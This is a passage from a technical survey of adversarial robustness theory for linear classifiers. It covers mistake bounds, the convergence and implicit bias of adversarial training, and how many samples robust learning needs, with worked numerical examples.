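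Ashkezari shows that the best possible number of mistakes for any class of classifiers equals the greatest depth of a binary tree that meets two conditions. Each node holds two clean inputs, one for each label, whose perturbation balls overlap. For every path down the tree, some classifier in the class gives the chosen labels throughout all the balls along that path. The opponent can follow such a tree from the top, showing a point in the overlap at each node and then revealing whichever of the two inputs makes the prediction wrong. With a perturbation budget of zero, the two inputs at each node coincide, and the depth becomes the Littlestone dimension, the standard measure for online learning without an attacker.

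For thresholds on a line, this depth is infinite. When the true threshold could still be anywhere in some interval with midpoint m, the opponent shows z = m. If the learner predicts positive, the opponent reveals the clean input m − ε with a negative label, so the threshold must lie above m. If the learner predicts negative, the opponent reveals m + ε with a positive label, so the threshold must lie at or below m. Either way, the learner has made a mistake and half the interval remains, on which the opponent can do the same again. So even if in every round some linear classifier withstands all the attacks so far, this does not guarantee a finite mistake bound for the perceptron or any other algorithm.

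When no classifier is perfect, Ashkezari bounds the regret, which is the number of the learner's mistakes minus the total robust loss of the best classifier in hindsight. Over T rounds, the optimal regret grows roughly as √(LT), where L is the depth of the largest tree. If the learner knows only that the true set of attacks belongs to a finite list, the bounds grow with the logarithm of the list's length.

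The problem becomes easy again for linear classifiers when the margin exceeds the attack budget ε. Suppose a fixed w* separates the clean inputs, which have length at most 1, with Euclidean margin γ > ε. The attacked inputs then have length at most 1 + ε, and w* separates them with margin at least γ − ε. The ordinary perceptron, updating on the attacked input z and ignoring the clean input x, makes at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² mistakes, the same bound that Charles and colleagues proved for a learner that must construct the attacks itself.

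## What gradient-based adversarial training converges to, and how fast

The adversarial perceptron stops once every training point has a margin above ε. Other forms of adversarial training have no such stopping point. Some repeatedly refit the classifier to a growing set of attacked examples. Others run gradient descent on a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, which is never zero, so w keeps changing as long as training runs. For these methods we need to know how long it takes to reach a margin of ε, and which of the many robust classifiers w approaches.

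### Refitting to attacked examples

Suppose that in each round the learner attacks its current classifier on every training example, adds the attacked examples to the data, and picks a new w that classifies everything collected so far correctly. Such a w always exists if ε is below the attainable margin γ. Charles and colleagues proved that if the learner may pick any such w, it can take a number of rounds exponential in the dimension d before only classifiers with a large margin are left.

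Their data set is a symmetric pair, the point (γ, 0, …, 0) with label +1 and its negation with label −1, under Euclidean attack. Consider the unit weight vectors

w_t = (m/γ, √(1 − m²/γ²)·v_t),

where v_t is a unit vector in the other d − 1 coordinates. Each of them has a margin of exactly m, which we take to be below ε. The attack on an earlier vector w_i moves the positive example x to x − εw_i. A later vector w_t gives this point the score m − ε⟨w_t,w_i⟩, so it classifies the point correctly whenever ⟨w_t,w_i⟩ < m/ε. The negative example works the same way. Each attack therefore rules out only those classifiers of this form that lie at a small angle to the one attacked, and the learner can continue with margin m for as long as it finds a v_t far enough in angle from all the earlier ones.

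A spherical code is a set of unit vectors with a minimum angle between them. At most d − 1 vectors in d − 1 dimensions can be mutually perpendicular, but if their inner products only have to stay below some fixed positive number, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with d. For γ = 1, ε = 0.5 and m = 0.25, the vectors v_t must be at least 62 degrees apart. Five such vectors fit when d = 3 and twelve when d = 4. When d = 1,001, a standard estimate for random vectors gives more than 10²³. In general, Charles and colleagues show that the learner can be stuck at margin m for ½·exp(c(d − 1)m²/(γ + m)²) rounds, where c is a universal constant.

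The theorem describes the worst case over both the data and the learner's choices. A learner that always picked the separator with the largest Euclidean margin would reach γ in the first round. The theorem shows only that perfectly fitting all the attacked examples is not enough by itself.

Keeping only the latest attacked examples can be worse. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, proves this for linear support vector machines under l_∞ attack, assuming that the features are independent given the label and have opposite means in the two classes. Take a weak feature that averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and let ε = 0.2. If its weight is positive, the attack shifts the positive class's average to −0.1, so the refitted weight is zero or negative. If the weight is negative,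 the next attack shifts the average from 0.1 to 0.3, and the sign flips back. With enough weak features and strong enough regularization, the weights never converge. In one of their experiments on synthetic data, a classifier trained this way had perfect accuracy on clean data and zero accuracy under attack. Minimizing the closed-form robust loss instead gives every such feature a weight of zero.

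### Gradient steps on the robust loss

Gradient training also uses only the latest attacked examples, but it takes a small step instead of refitting completely. For the logistic loss under Euclidean attack, Charles and colleagues proved that this reaches margin ε in polynomially many steps. Suppose all n inputs have length at most 1, training starts at w = 0 with a first step of size 1, and the later steps have a constant size η of at most 1/(2ε/(γ − ε) + (1 + ε)²). After t steps, the average robust loss is at most

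1/t + (1/4 + ln²t/(γ − ε)²)/(η(t − 1)).

Convex losses with kinks generally allow only a rate of 1/√t, and the robust loss has a kink at w = 0. The proof avoids the kink with an argument like the perceptron's. The first step moves w at least (γ − ε)/2 away from zero in the direction of the best classifier, and w stays at least that far from zero afterward. The loss is smooth away from zero, so the standard analysis for smooth losses applies.

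An example with an attacked score below zero has a logistic loss above ln 2. If the average loss is at most (ln 2)/n, no example can have a loss that high, so w has a margin of at least ε. The number of steps needed to reach this average loss grows slightly faster than n/(η(γ − ε)²). The permitted η shrinks in proportion to γ − ε as the gap closes, so the full dependence is closer to n/(γ − ε)³. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, has a high-probability bound with the same cubic dependence for the average of all the weight vectors so far.

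These bounds are much weaker than the perceptron's. For γ = 0.5, ε = 0.4 and n = 100, the bound for gradient descent is about 45 million steps, each using all 100 examples, while the adversarial perceptron needs at most 196 updates. Both are upper bounds, so they don't show which method is faster on a given data set. The logistic result adds a guarantee for a loss that people commonly use.

Gradient descent on clean data can be exponentially slow to reach the same margin. Charles and colleagues use the single example x = (1, 0) with label +1 and a step size of 1, and start from w = (0, c). The gradient never changes the second weight. The first weight is at most ln(t + 1) after t steps, and it must reach εc/√(1 − ε²) for the margin to be ε, which takes at least exp(εc/√(1 − ε²)) − 1 steps. (Their theorem states the larger bound exp(c/(1 − ε)), but the last inequality in the proof is reversed.)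 For c = 10 and ε = 0.9, that is over 900 million steps. Gradient descent on the robust loss takes only 13 steps from the same starting point, because the attack term −εw/||w||₂ directly shrinks the useless second weight. The slowness in this example depends on the bad starting point, since clean training from w = 0 would reach the largest possible margin after one step.

### The mixed-norm margin

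If ε < γ_p, the robust logistic loss has no minimizer. Scaling up any w that withstands the attack lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as w grows without limit. This can happen along many directions, and the training method determines which of them w approaches. Researchers call this tendency the method's implicit bias.

For gradient descent, Li and colleagues showed that w tends to the direction that attains the mixed-norm margin,

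max over ||w||₂ = 1 of minᵢ (yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε||w||_q).

This is the largest Euclidean margin on the data after the worst l_p attack of size ε. The attack enters through ||w||_q, but ||w||₂ fixes the scale of w. For the pure l_p margin, ||w||_q would also fix the scale, so the term with ε would be a constant and would not affect which w is best.

The Euclidean norm comes from the update. Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ again, and take the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss once the scores are large. Each step adds to w a positive multiple of

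Σᵢ aᵢ(zᵢ − εs),

where aᵢ = exp(−attacked score of example i) and s is the subgradient of ||w||_q that describes the worst attack. As w grows, the gaps between the scores grow with it, and the exponential makes the examples with the lowest attacked scores dominate the sum. If the direction of w settles down, so does s, and w becomes proportional to a weighted sum of the vectors zᵢ − εs for those examples alone. This is the optimality condition for the problem

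minimize ||w||₂² subject to yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 + ε||w||_q for every i,

which is the mixed-norm problem in another form. A classifier with the largest pure l_p margin satisfies a different condition, in which a weighted sum of the zᵢ is proportional to s instead of to w. For p = 2 the vectors s and w are parallel, so the two conditions agree and the mixed-norm margin is simply γ_2 − ε. For other p they generally disagree. The argument assumes that the direction settles, and Li and colleagues prove separately that it does when the step size is small enough.

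They also show that the same classifier minimizes ||w||₂ + λ||w||_q among all w with yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1, for some λ that depends on ε. The margin is named after this mixture of two norms. As ε approaches γ_p, the solution approaches a classifier with the largest l_p margin. For any smaller ε, the solution withstands every attack of size up to ε, but may not withstand attacks much larger than that.

If ε > γ_p, the loss has a finite minimizer. The attack lowers every score by ε||w||_q, so the exponential robust loss equals the clean loss multiplied by exp(ε||w||_q), and its logarithm is the logarithm of the clean loss plus an ordinary penalty ε||w||_q. Unlike the perceptron loss's minimizer, this one can still be a useful classifier, but it is w = 0 whenever the average of the zᵢ has an l_p norm of at most ε.

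### A worked example with one point

Take the single example x = (10, 1) with label +1 and an l_∞ attack. For nonnegative weights, the attacked score is

10w₁ + w₂ − ε(w₁ + w₂) = (10 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂.

The vector of Euclidean length 1 that maximizes this points along (10 − ε, 1 − ε) when ε is below 1. Once ε reaches 1, the second coefficient is zero or negative, so the best choice is to drop the second feature.

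| Budget ε during training | Direction w tends to | Its l_∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 1) | 9.18 |
| 0.5 | (19, 1) | 9.55 |
| 0.9 | (91, 1) | 9.90 |
| from 1 up to 10 | (1, 0) | 10 |

The largest attainable l_∞ margin is γ_∞ = 10, and only (1, 0) reaches it. A learner that maximized the l_∞ margin alone would return (1, 0) at every attack budget, including zero. Gradient descent reaches (1, 0) only when the attack budget used in training is large enough to cancel the weaker feature.

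The differences in the table are small because the second feature has little effect, but they become large when there are many weak features, as in the earlier pair ±μ where the first entry of μ is 1 and a hundred others are 0.2. The same calculation subtracts ε from every entry of μ and replaces negative results with zero. Clean training tends to a classifier with an l_∞ margin of 0.24. Adversarial training raises this only to 0.27 with ε = 0.1, and to 0.56 with ε = 0.19. At ε = 0.2 the weak features get zero weight and the margin reaches 1, the largest possible. A learner who expects attacks of size 0.1 therefore gets a classifier that withstands them and somewhat larger ones, although one nearly four times as robust exists.

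### How fast the direction settles

With a constant step size, w approaches its limit very slowly. Under l_p attack, Li and colleagues bound 1 − cos(angle between w and its limit) by a multiple of log n/log t, but their step sizes have to be exponentially small in √d. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) remove that restriction for logistic regression under l_∞ attack. They prove that on robustly separable data, starting from zero, w converges to the same mixed-norm direction for every constant step size η > 0.

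Their proof splits w into a part along the limit direction and a part perpendicular to it. If γ* is the mixed-norm margin, the part along the limit has length at least

(1/γ*)·ln(1 + ηγ*²t/2)

after t steps. The perpendicular part can grow too, but only up to a constant times ln ln t. The normalized weight vector is therefore within a constant times ln ln t/ln t of its limit, where the earlier result gave 1/√(ln t).

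The new rate cannot be improved in general. Feng and Paudice give two positive examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with ε = 1/4. When both weights are positive, the attack turns these into (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The limit direction is (1, 0), because the second feature is zero in the attacked first example, which is the harder one. But the second example keeps increasing the second weight. A short calculation shows that the first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the ratio of the second to the first is about ln ln t/ln t. By this estimate, the ratio is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion.

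Under Euclidean attack, the learner can speed up convergence by choosing the budget ε well. The limit is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier for every ε < γ_2, so ε affects only the speed. Li and colleagues show that the part of w perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded if the examples closest to the boundary span the whole space, and that the length of w grows roughly like ln t/(γ_2 − ε). If the learner sets γ_2 − ε to about 1/√T for a run of T steps, w reaches a length of about √T, up to logarithmic factors. Coming within a distance τ of the limit then takes on the order of 1/τ² steps, compared with exp(1/τ) for clean training. The learner must already know γ_2 almost exactly, because the adversarial loss has a finite minimizer when ε is slightly above γ_2.

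Another remedy is to change the step size. The gradient of the exponential loss shrinks along with the loss, so constant step sizes produce ever smaller movements. Wang and colleagues divide each step by the current loss, which makes w grow in proportion to the number of steps. They measure progress by how far the margin of w on attacked data falls short of the mixed-norm margin:

| Method | Attack norms | Shortfall after T steps |
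|---|---|---|
| Steps divided by the loss | 1 < p ≤ 2 | log n/T |
| The same with Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum | 1 < p ≤ 2 | log n/T² |
| The same with Nesterov acceleration | 2 < p < ∞ | log n/T |

The distance to the limit direction shrinks as the square root of these rates. The constants depend on the dimension, except for p = 2, and the results do not cover l_1 and l_∞ attacks. The theorems also require ε to be less than half of γ_2/||w₂||_q (at most a third with acceleration), where w₂ is the unit vector with the largest Euclidean margin, γ_2, on the clean data. This ratio is the l_p margin of w₂, so an ordinary maximum-margin classifier already withstands at least twice any budget the theorems cover. The fast rates are unproven for the larger budgets at which adversarial training is most needed.

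### A loss that can stay high and keep rising

When gradient descent runs on clean separable data with a large constant step size, the logistic loss may rise and fall at first, but after some transition time it falls at every step. A step size proportional to the planned number of steps T brings the loss down to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice show that both properties can fail under l_∞ attack. For any budget ε between 0 and 2 and any T > 64/ε, they construct a data set on which gradient descent, with any constant step size, still has a loss above a positive constant after T steps, where the constant depends only on ε. If training continues forever on this data set, the loss also rises infinitely often.

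The data set has one positive example, whose first feature is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ features are each 1/(4T²). These small features are far below ε, so the best robust classifier ignores them and has a mixed-norm margin of 2 − ε.

Gradient descent also puts weight on the small features. At w = 0 there is no attack, so the first step raises every weight in proportion to its feature. For T = 100, ε = 1 and η = 1, the first weight becomes 1 and each small weight becomes 1/80,000. The 1.6 billion small weights together add 20,000 to ||w||₁, so the attack lowers the clean score of 2.5 by about 20,000. The next step pushes all the small weights far below zero, and the attack then changes sign and pushes them back up. When η is large, the first feature contributes at most 4ηT to the attacked score during the first T steps, while the small features subtract at least εηT²/2, which is more than eight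 times as much.

Small steps fail because the attacked score cannot exceed 4ηT after T steps. With η = 1/T, the score is therefore at most 4 and the loss is at least 0.018.

The later rises in the loss have the same cause as the early oscillations. All the small features are equal, so their weights switch sign together. When the weights end up further from zero than before, ||w||₁ jumps and the loss can rise. Balcan and colleagues found the same flipping for complete refitting, but on a fixed data set the gradient steps eventually shrink, and the oscillations shrink with them.

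Feng and Paudice also prove that the loss on each fixed data set falls to zero at a rate of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the negative result because the two results choose the data set and the number of steps in different orders. In the convergence theorem, the data set is given and t then grows without limit, and the constant in the rate depends on the data, including the dimension. In the negative result, T is chosen first and the data set is built to suit it, with more features for larger T. After step T, the loss on that data set still goes to zero eventually, though it can rise infinitely often along the way, as the sequence 1, 2, 1/2, 1, 1/4, 1/2, … does.

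The result therefore rules out a single bound on the loss that holds in every dimension. It has little bearing on data sets of ordinary size, because the construction needs 19 million features to keep the loss high for 33 steps. T cannot be smaller than 33, since ε is below 2.

The failure is also specific to methods that measure w by its Euclidean length. The variant of the adversarial perceptron whose bound grows with ln d makes at most about 1,900 updates on this data set when ε = 1 and T = 10,000. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, would never change the small weights in that case.

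### Matching the optimizer to the attack

Coordinate descent and gradient descent both belong to a family called steepest descent. At each step, a method in this family moves w in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, and the methods differ in the norm ||·||_r they use to measure that length. Gradient descent uses r = 2 and coordinate descent r = 1. Tsilivis and colleagues extended the result on mixed-norm margins to the whole family. In the limit of very small steps, with the exponential loss and robustly separable data, steepest descent reaches the largest possible value of

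minᵢ (yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε||w||_q)/||w||_r.

If r = q, this is the l_p margin minus ε, so the method attains γ_p for any training budget ε. Against an l_∞ attacker, the method with r = q is coordinate descent. On the example x = (10, 1), it changes only the first weight and moves directly to (1, 0), even with ε = 0.

A mismatch between r and q can also hurt on new data. Suppose the true weights and the inputs each have only k nonzero entries, all of about unit size. For classifiers with the largest margin on attacked data, the upper bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues on the robust risk under l_∞ attack contain these terms, up to constant factors:

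- limit of coordinate descent: (k√(ln d) + εk)/√n,
- limit of gradient descent: (k + ε√(kd))/√n.

Without an attack, the two are nearly the same. When k = 4 and d = 10,000, however, the attack adds 4ε to the numerator for coordinate descent and 200ε for gradient descent.

They tested the predictions on synthetic data under l_∞ attack, with budgets set as a fraction of the training set's attainable margin. When both the true weights and the inputs were dense, the methods generalized about equally well without an attack. Under attack, with few training examples, the drop in accuracy from training to test data was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent, although the bounds had predicted roughly equal performance. With dense weights and sparse inputs, where the bounds favour gradient descent, coordinate descent had no advantage. The choice of method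 also stops mattering as ε approaches γ_∞, because the few classifiers that still withstand the attack are all close to attaining γ_∞.

How the weights are parameterized can matter as much as the optimizer. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a linear classifier in which each weight is a difference of two squares, w_j = a_j² − b_j², and ran ordinary gradient descent on the a_j and b_j. The smallest value of a_j² + b_j² that produces a given w_j is |w_j|, so favoring a small Euclidean norm in the new variables amounts to favoring a small ||w||₁. This model can represent exactly the same classifiers as the ordinary one, but in the simulations it performed much like coordinate descent. The theory for it is less complete, since it guarantees only convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions.

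We have no comparable formula for neural networks, and the better optimizer has to be found by trial. For networks with one hidden layer that distinguished handwritten 2s from 7s under l_∞ attacks of size 0.2, steepest descent in the l_∞ norm beat gradient descent by about 4 percentage points in robust test accuracy. Both methods reached perfect accuracy on the attacked training data. Gradient descent did better for convolutional networks on all ten digits.

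## How many samples robust linear classification needs

The mistake bounds and convergence results so far concern the training points, but the goal is a small robust risk on new inputs. In the worst case over all input distributions, achieving this takes no more examples than ordinary classification. For data that are easy to classify without an attacker, however, it can take on the order of d times as many, where d is the input dimension.

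### Adversarial VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed to guarantee successful learning on any distribution grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which is d + 1 for linear classifiers with an offset.

Cullina and colleagues extend the idea to attacks. Take n labelled examples. Each classifier withstands the attack on some of them and fails on the rest, which gives a pattern of n yes-or-no entries. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest n for which some set of examples produces all 2ⁿ patterns. For linear classifiers with an offset it is again d + 1, for every l_p attack and every budget. The proof that it can't be larger takes four steps:

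1. Scale every classifier so that ||w||_q = 1. It then withstands the attack on example i exactly when mᵢ = yᵢ(⟨w,xᵢ⟩ + b) is greater than ε.
2. The list (m₁, …, m_n) is a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in w and b, so all such lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1.
3. If n > d + 1, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to this subspace. Choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least 0, which means at least one entry is positive.
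4. Suppose a classifier withstood the attack exactly where vᵢ > 0. Then Σᵢ vᵢ(mᵢ − ε) would be positive. But Σᵢ vᵢmᵢ = 0, so the sum equals −εΣᵢ vᵢ, which is at most 0. No classifier produces this pattern.

Conversely, d + 1 points in general position produce all the patterns if they are far enough apart to make the attack negligible. The attacker matters only through the threshold ε in step 1, which is the same for every example and every scaled classifier.

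It follows that the linear classifier with the fewest robust errors on n training examples has a robust risk within about √(d/n) of the lowest possible for a linear classifier, up to a logarithmic factor. Dohmatob proves the same rate for the minimizer of the smoothed loss described earlier, for every attack budget, provided that the scores don't concentrate at single values. No learner can improve on this rate in general, even without an attacker. Both upper bounds are on the gap between a classifier's robust risk and that of the best linear classifier. The attacker also raises the best linear classifier's robust risk, and more data can't reduce that increase.

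For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension can be much larger than the ordinary one. Cullina and colleagues consider classifiers on a grid of points with integer coordinates, each of which labels a single point c positive and everything else negative. No classifier in this class labels two points positive, so the VC dimension is 1. Now take d negative examples, where the i-th has −1 in coordinate i and +1 elsewhere, and an l_∞ attacker with budget 1. If c consists of zeros and ones, the attacker can move example i to c, where it is misclassified, exactly when the i-th coordinate of c is 0. Any pattern of failures on the d examples can therefore be produced by choosing c, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d.

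### Attacks that differ from input to input

The four-step proof also assumes that the attacker has the same set of possible changes at every input. This assumption fails for a spammer who can't add a word that the message already contains. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves a bound that allows any set of changes at each input. If a class of finite VC dimension D contains a classifier with zero robust risk, a learner can reach a robust risk of order D/n from n examples. The previous bound on the number of examples was exponential in D.

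The learner draws many random subsamples of the training set, finds a classifier with the fewest robust errors on each, and predicts by majority vote. A single such classifier may be easy to fool near most inputs, but to fool the vote, the attacker has to find one altered input that at least half of the classifiers get wrong. Montasser shows that for most inputs no such alteration exists.

A majority vote is enough if the number of linear classifiers voting is proportional to d. Under ordinary l_p attacks, this improves little on the result of Cullina and colleagues, which already bounds the error by d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, when the data are robustly separable. The majority vote is also not a linear classifier, so the closed form for the worst attack no longer applies.

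### Rademacher complexity

Bounds based on dimension are empty when d is larger than n, although linear classifiers often work well there. Rademacher complexity gives bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead. It measures how well a class of functions can match pure noise. Give each training example a random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and compute

𝓡 = average over σ of max over f in the class of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ,yᵢ).

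Take a loss between 0 and 1 that equals 1 for every score of at most 0 and changes by at most L per unit of score. Let 𝓡_ε be the Rademacher complexity of the attacked scores. With probability at least 95%, every classifier in the class then satisfies

robust risk ≤ average robust training loss + 2L𝓡_ε + 4.1/√n.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out 𝓡_ε for linear classifiers under l_∞ attack. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, did so for every l_p attack. Both papers constrain the weights to ||w||_s ≤ W, where s need not equal q.

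By the closed form, the attacked score is yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε||w||_q. Its average against the random signs is

(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ(yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε||w||_q) = ⟨w,u⟩ − εv||w||_q,

with u = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ. Maximizing ⟨w,u⟩ alone gives the ordinary complexity 𝓡₀. The other term matters when v happens to be negative, since a w with a large ||w||_q then matches the noise better. Under the limit on the weights, ||w||_q can be as large as WK, where

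K = max(1, d^(1/q − 1/s)).

The negative part of v averages at most 1/(2√n), so

𝓡_ε ≤ 𝓡₀ + εWK/(2√n).

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that 𝓡_ε is at least as large as both 𝓡₀ and εWK/(2√(2n)), so the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. For l_∞ attacks, K = d^(1 − 1/s). Yin and colleagues had already found this dependence on d, with looser constants. The table gives K for the usual norms.

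| Attack | l_1 limit on w | l_2 limit on w | l_∞ limit on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l_2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| l_∞ | 1 | √d | d |

The dependence on dimension disappears whenever s ≤ q, so Awasthi and colleagues recommend regularizing with a norm that meets this condition. For l_∞ attacks, the only such norm is l_1. Regularizing with it helps only if some good classifier has a small l_1 norm. If the best weights are all of similar size, ||w||₁ is about √d times ||w||₂, so W has to grow by a factor of about √d, which cancels the reduction in K.

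For Euclidean limits, the extra term can be small relative to the rest of the bound, despite its factor of √d. Without an attack, 𝓡₀ is at most WR₂/√n, where R₂ is the largest Euclidean length of an input. If each input has d entries of size about 1, then R₂ is also about √d, and an l_∞ attack with ε = 0.1 raises the upper bound by only about 5%. The extra term dominates when ε√d, the Euclidean length of the attack, is large compared with the lengths of the inputs, as it can be for sparse data.

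The extra term exists only because ||w||_q varies within the class. If every classifier had ||w||_q = W, the attack would lower all scores by the same εW, and the resulting term −εvW would average to zero over the random signs. The proof for the adversarial VC dimension scales the classifiers this way, so no similar term appears there. The lower bound on 𝓡_ε shows only that some classifier in the class may perform better on the training set than on new data, and a sensible learner need not choose that classifier. Proving that robustness requires more data would take a lower bound that holds for every learner.

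### Separable data with and without room to spare

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a lower bound for data that some linear classifier classifies correctly under every attack of size ε, but that none classifies correctly under larger attacks. The data's Euclidean diameter is also at most a fixed multiple of its Euclidean margin, so a maximum-margin learner trained on n samples has an ordinary error of order 1/n in any dimension d. Yet for every learner and every n, some distribution of this kind makes the expected robust risk at least of order d/n. The result holds for all p > 1, including p = ∞.

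In this construction, the inputs lie on d parallel line segments, each with a gap near the middle. Points below the gap are negative and points above it are positive. The gaps are only just wide enough for the attack, so a robust boundary has to pass through the midpoint of every gap, whereas without an attacker it may cross each gap anywhere. Each segment receives about n/d of the examples, and the one closest to the gap is typically d/n of the segment's length away. The learner can't locate the gap more precisely than that, so it misplaces the boundary by about that much on a typical segment.

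The picture changes when the data are separable with room to spare, meaning that the mixed-norm margin γ* is positive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues run the adversarial perceptron once through the training set and stop it after a random number of examples, chosen uniformly from 0 to n. Its expected robust risk is then at most

R²/(γ*²(n + 1)),

where R is the largest Euclidean length of any input the attacker can produce. The proof starts from the familiar mistake bound. On n + 1 random examples, the algorithm makes at most R²/γ*² updates, and it updates exactly when the current w fails to withstand the attack on the next example. That next example is a fresh one, so the chance of an update equals the expected robust risk of the current w. Averaged over the n + 1 possible stopping points, this chance is at most the mistake bound divided by n + 1.

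The same conversion works for any online algorithm with a mistake bound, including the variants for other norms. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also extend it to classifiers with an offset, with a bound that is worse by a constant factor, and to kernel classifiers, which are linear in a transformed version of the input. For kernel classifiers, the learner has to search for the worst attack numerically.

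### A numerical comparison

Comparing this with a dimension-based bound requires a version of the latter with an explicit constant, which we derive here. Suppose the learner chooses the w with the largest mixed-norm margin on the training examples. Finding this w is a convex problem with d unknowns and one constraint per example. By Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, at most d of the constraints determine its solution. Therefore, at most d of n + 1 random examples change the solution when left out. For each of the others, the solution found without the example still classifies it correctly under attack. The expected robust risk after n examples is thus at most d/(n + 1).

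Suppose d = 1,000, the inputs have length at most 1, the attack is Euclidean, and γ_2 = 0.5. The table shows how many examples each bound requires for an expected robust risk of 1%.

| Budget ε | Bound from the margin | Bound from the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100,000 |
| 0.25 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 19,600 | 100,000 |
| 0.45 | 84,100 | 100,000 |
| 0.49 | 2,220,100 | 100,000 |

Both columns are guarantees, so the learner can rely on whichever is smaller. For small budgets, the margin bound is far better and holds regardless of the dimension. As ε approaches the attainable margin, the margin bound grows without limit and the dimension bound becomes the smaller one. The lower bound applies in this regime.

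The margin bound does not include the dimension d explicitly, but R and γ* can both depend on it. In the earlier data set, one feature equals the label and the others are irrelevant values of ±1. With d = 10,000 and an l_∞ budget of 0.5, the Euclidean mistake bound was 90,000, so the margin bound requires 9 million examples for a robust risk of 1%. The dimension-based bound requires 1 million, and the variant of the adversarial perceptron whose mistake bound grows with ln d requires about 42,600.

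### Gaussian and binary data

The idea that robust learning needs more data goes back to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper's main model has two overlapping classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ has length √d and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). A single example (x, y) is then enough to reach an ordinary error of 1%, by setting the classifier's weight vector to w = yx.

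Under l_∞ attack with a budget ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough to reach a robust error of 1% by averaging yᵢxᵢ. For smaller ε, one example still suffices. When σ is as large as the model allows, any learner with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error close to 1/2, no better than always predicting the same label, even if it can use nonlinear classifiers. The attack in the proof adds the same perturbation to every example in a class, so the attacker doesn't need to see the classifier.

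Robust classification needs more examples because noise in the weights can make an attack succeed even when it causes almost no clean errors. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 3 and ε = 0.5. The weights from one example equal θ plus noise of size 3. On a fresh input, the score y⟨w,x⟩ averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 950, so clean errors practically never happen. The errors in the individual weights largely cancel in this sum but not in ||w||₁, which is about 25,000. The attack lowers the score by ε||w||₁, or about 12,600, and succeeds almost every time. Averaging ten examples shrinks the noise and brings ||w||₁ down to about 11,400, so the attack lowers the score by only 5,700 and almost always fails.

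Their other model has binary features. Each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with yθ_j with probability 1/2 + τ, where θ_j is also +1 or −1 and τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a small ordinary error, but a linear classifier needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to do much better than chance under l_∞ attacks with budget ε. The dependence on d is no stronger than in the Gaussian model, despite the higher power of d in this bound, because the theorem covers only budgets below 3τ, which keeps ε²d at most of order √d. For larger budgets no amount of data would help, because the average signal in each feature is only 2τ.

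For binary data, a slightly nonlinear classifier removes the need for extra samples. Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any l_∞ attack with ε < 1, so one example is again enough. The extra samples are therefore needed only because the classifier must be linear, whereas in the Gaussian model the data distribution itself makes them necessary.

### Why the results do not conflict

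Schmidt and colleagues left open how many examples robust linear classification needs for arbitrary distributions, and Cullina and colleagues answered the question the same year. Schmidt and colleagues found that an attacker increases the number of examples needed in a Gaussian model, whereas Cullina and colleagues found no such increase in the VC bound, which covers all distributions. The hardest distribution requires a number of examples proportional to the dimension d even without an attacker. The Gaussian model requires far fewer, so an attacker can make it much harder without exceeding the VC bound. In 10,000 dimensions, the Gaussian requirement rises from one example to the order of 100ε², while the worst-case requirement remains proportional to 10,000.

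The segments of Bhattacharjee and colleagues are easy to learn without an attack because their Euclidean margin is large, but under attack they require as many samples as the VC bound allows, up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict their upper bound, which is infinite here because the data have zero mixed-norm margin.

Robust learning also needs more examples on Gaussian data for a different reason than on separable data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues restate a 2020 generalization by Dan and colleagues, in which the excess risk on a pair of Gaussian classes is roughly d/n times the smallest achievable risk, with or without an attacker. Robust learning is slower there because the attack makes the classes overlap more, which raises the smallest achievable risk. On the line segments, that risk is zero with or without an attacker, and the learner needs the extra examples to locate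 the gaps.

All of these counts except the perceptron's and the convex program's ignore computing time, and with noisy labels fast algorithms may need far more data. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) considers inputs from a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The goal is a classifier whose ordinary error exceeds the best linear classifier's by at most a, with few inputs close to the decision boundary. The paper's algorithm uses about d^(1/a²) examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, whereas d/a² would be enough with unlimited computing time. The best known algorithm for the same problem without an attacker takes just as long.

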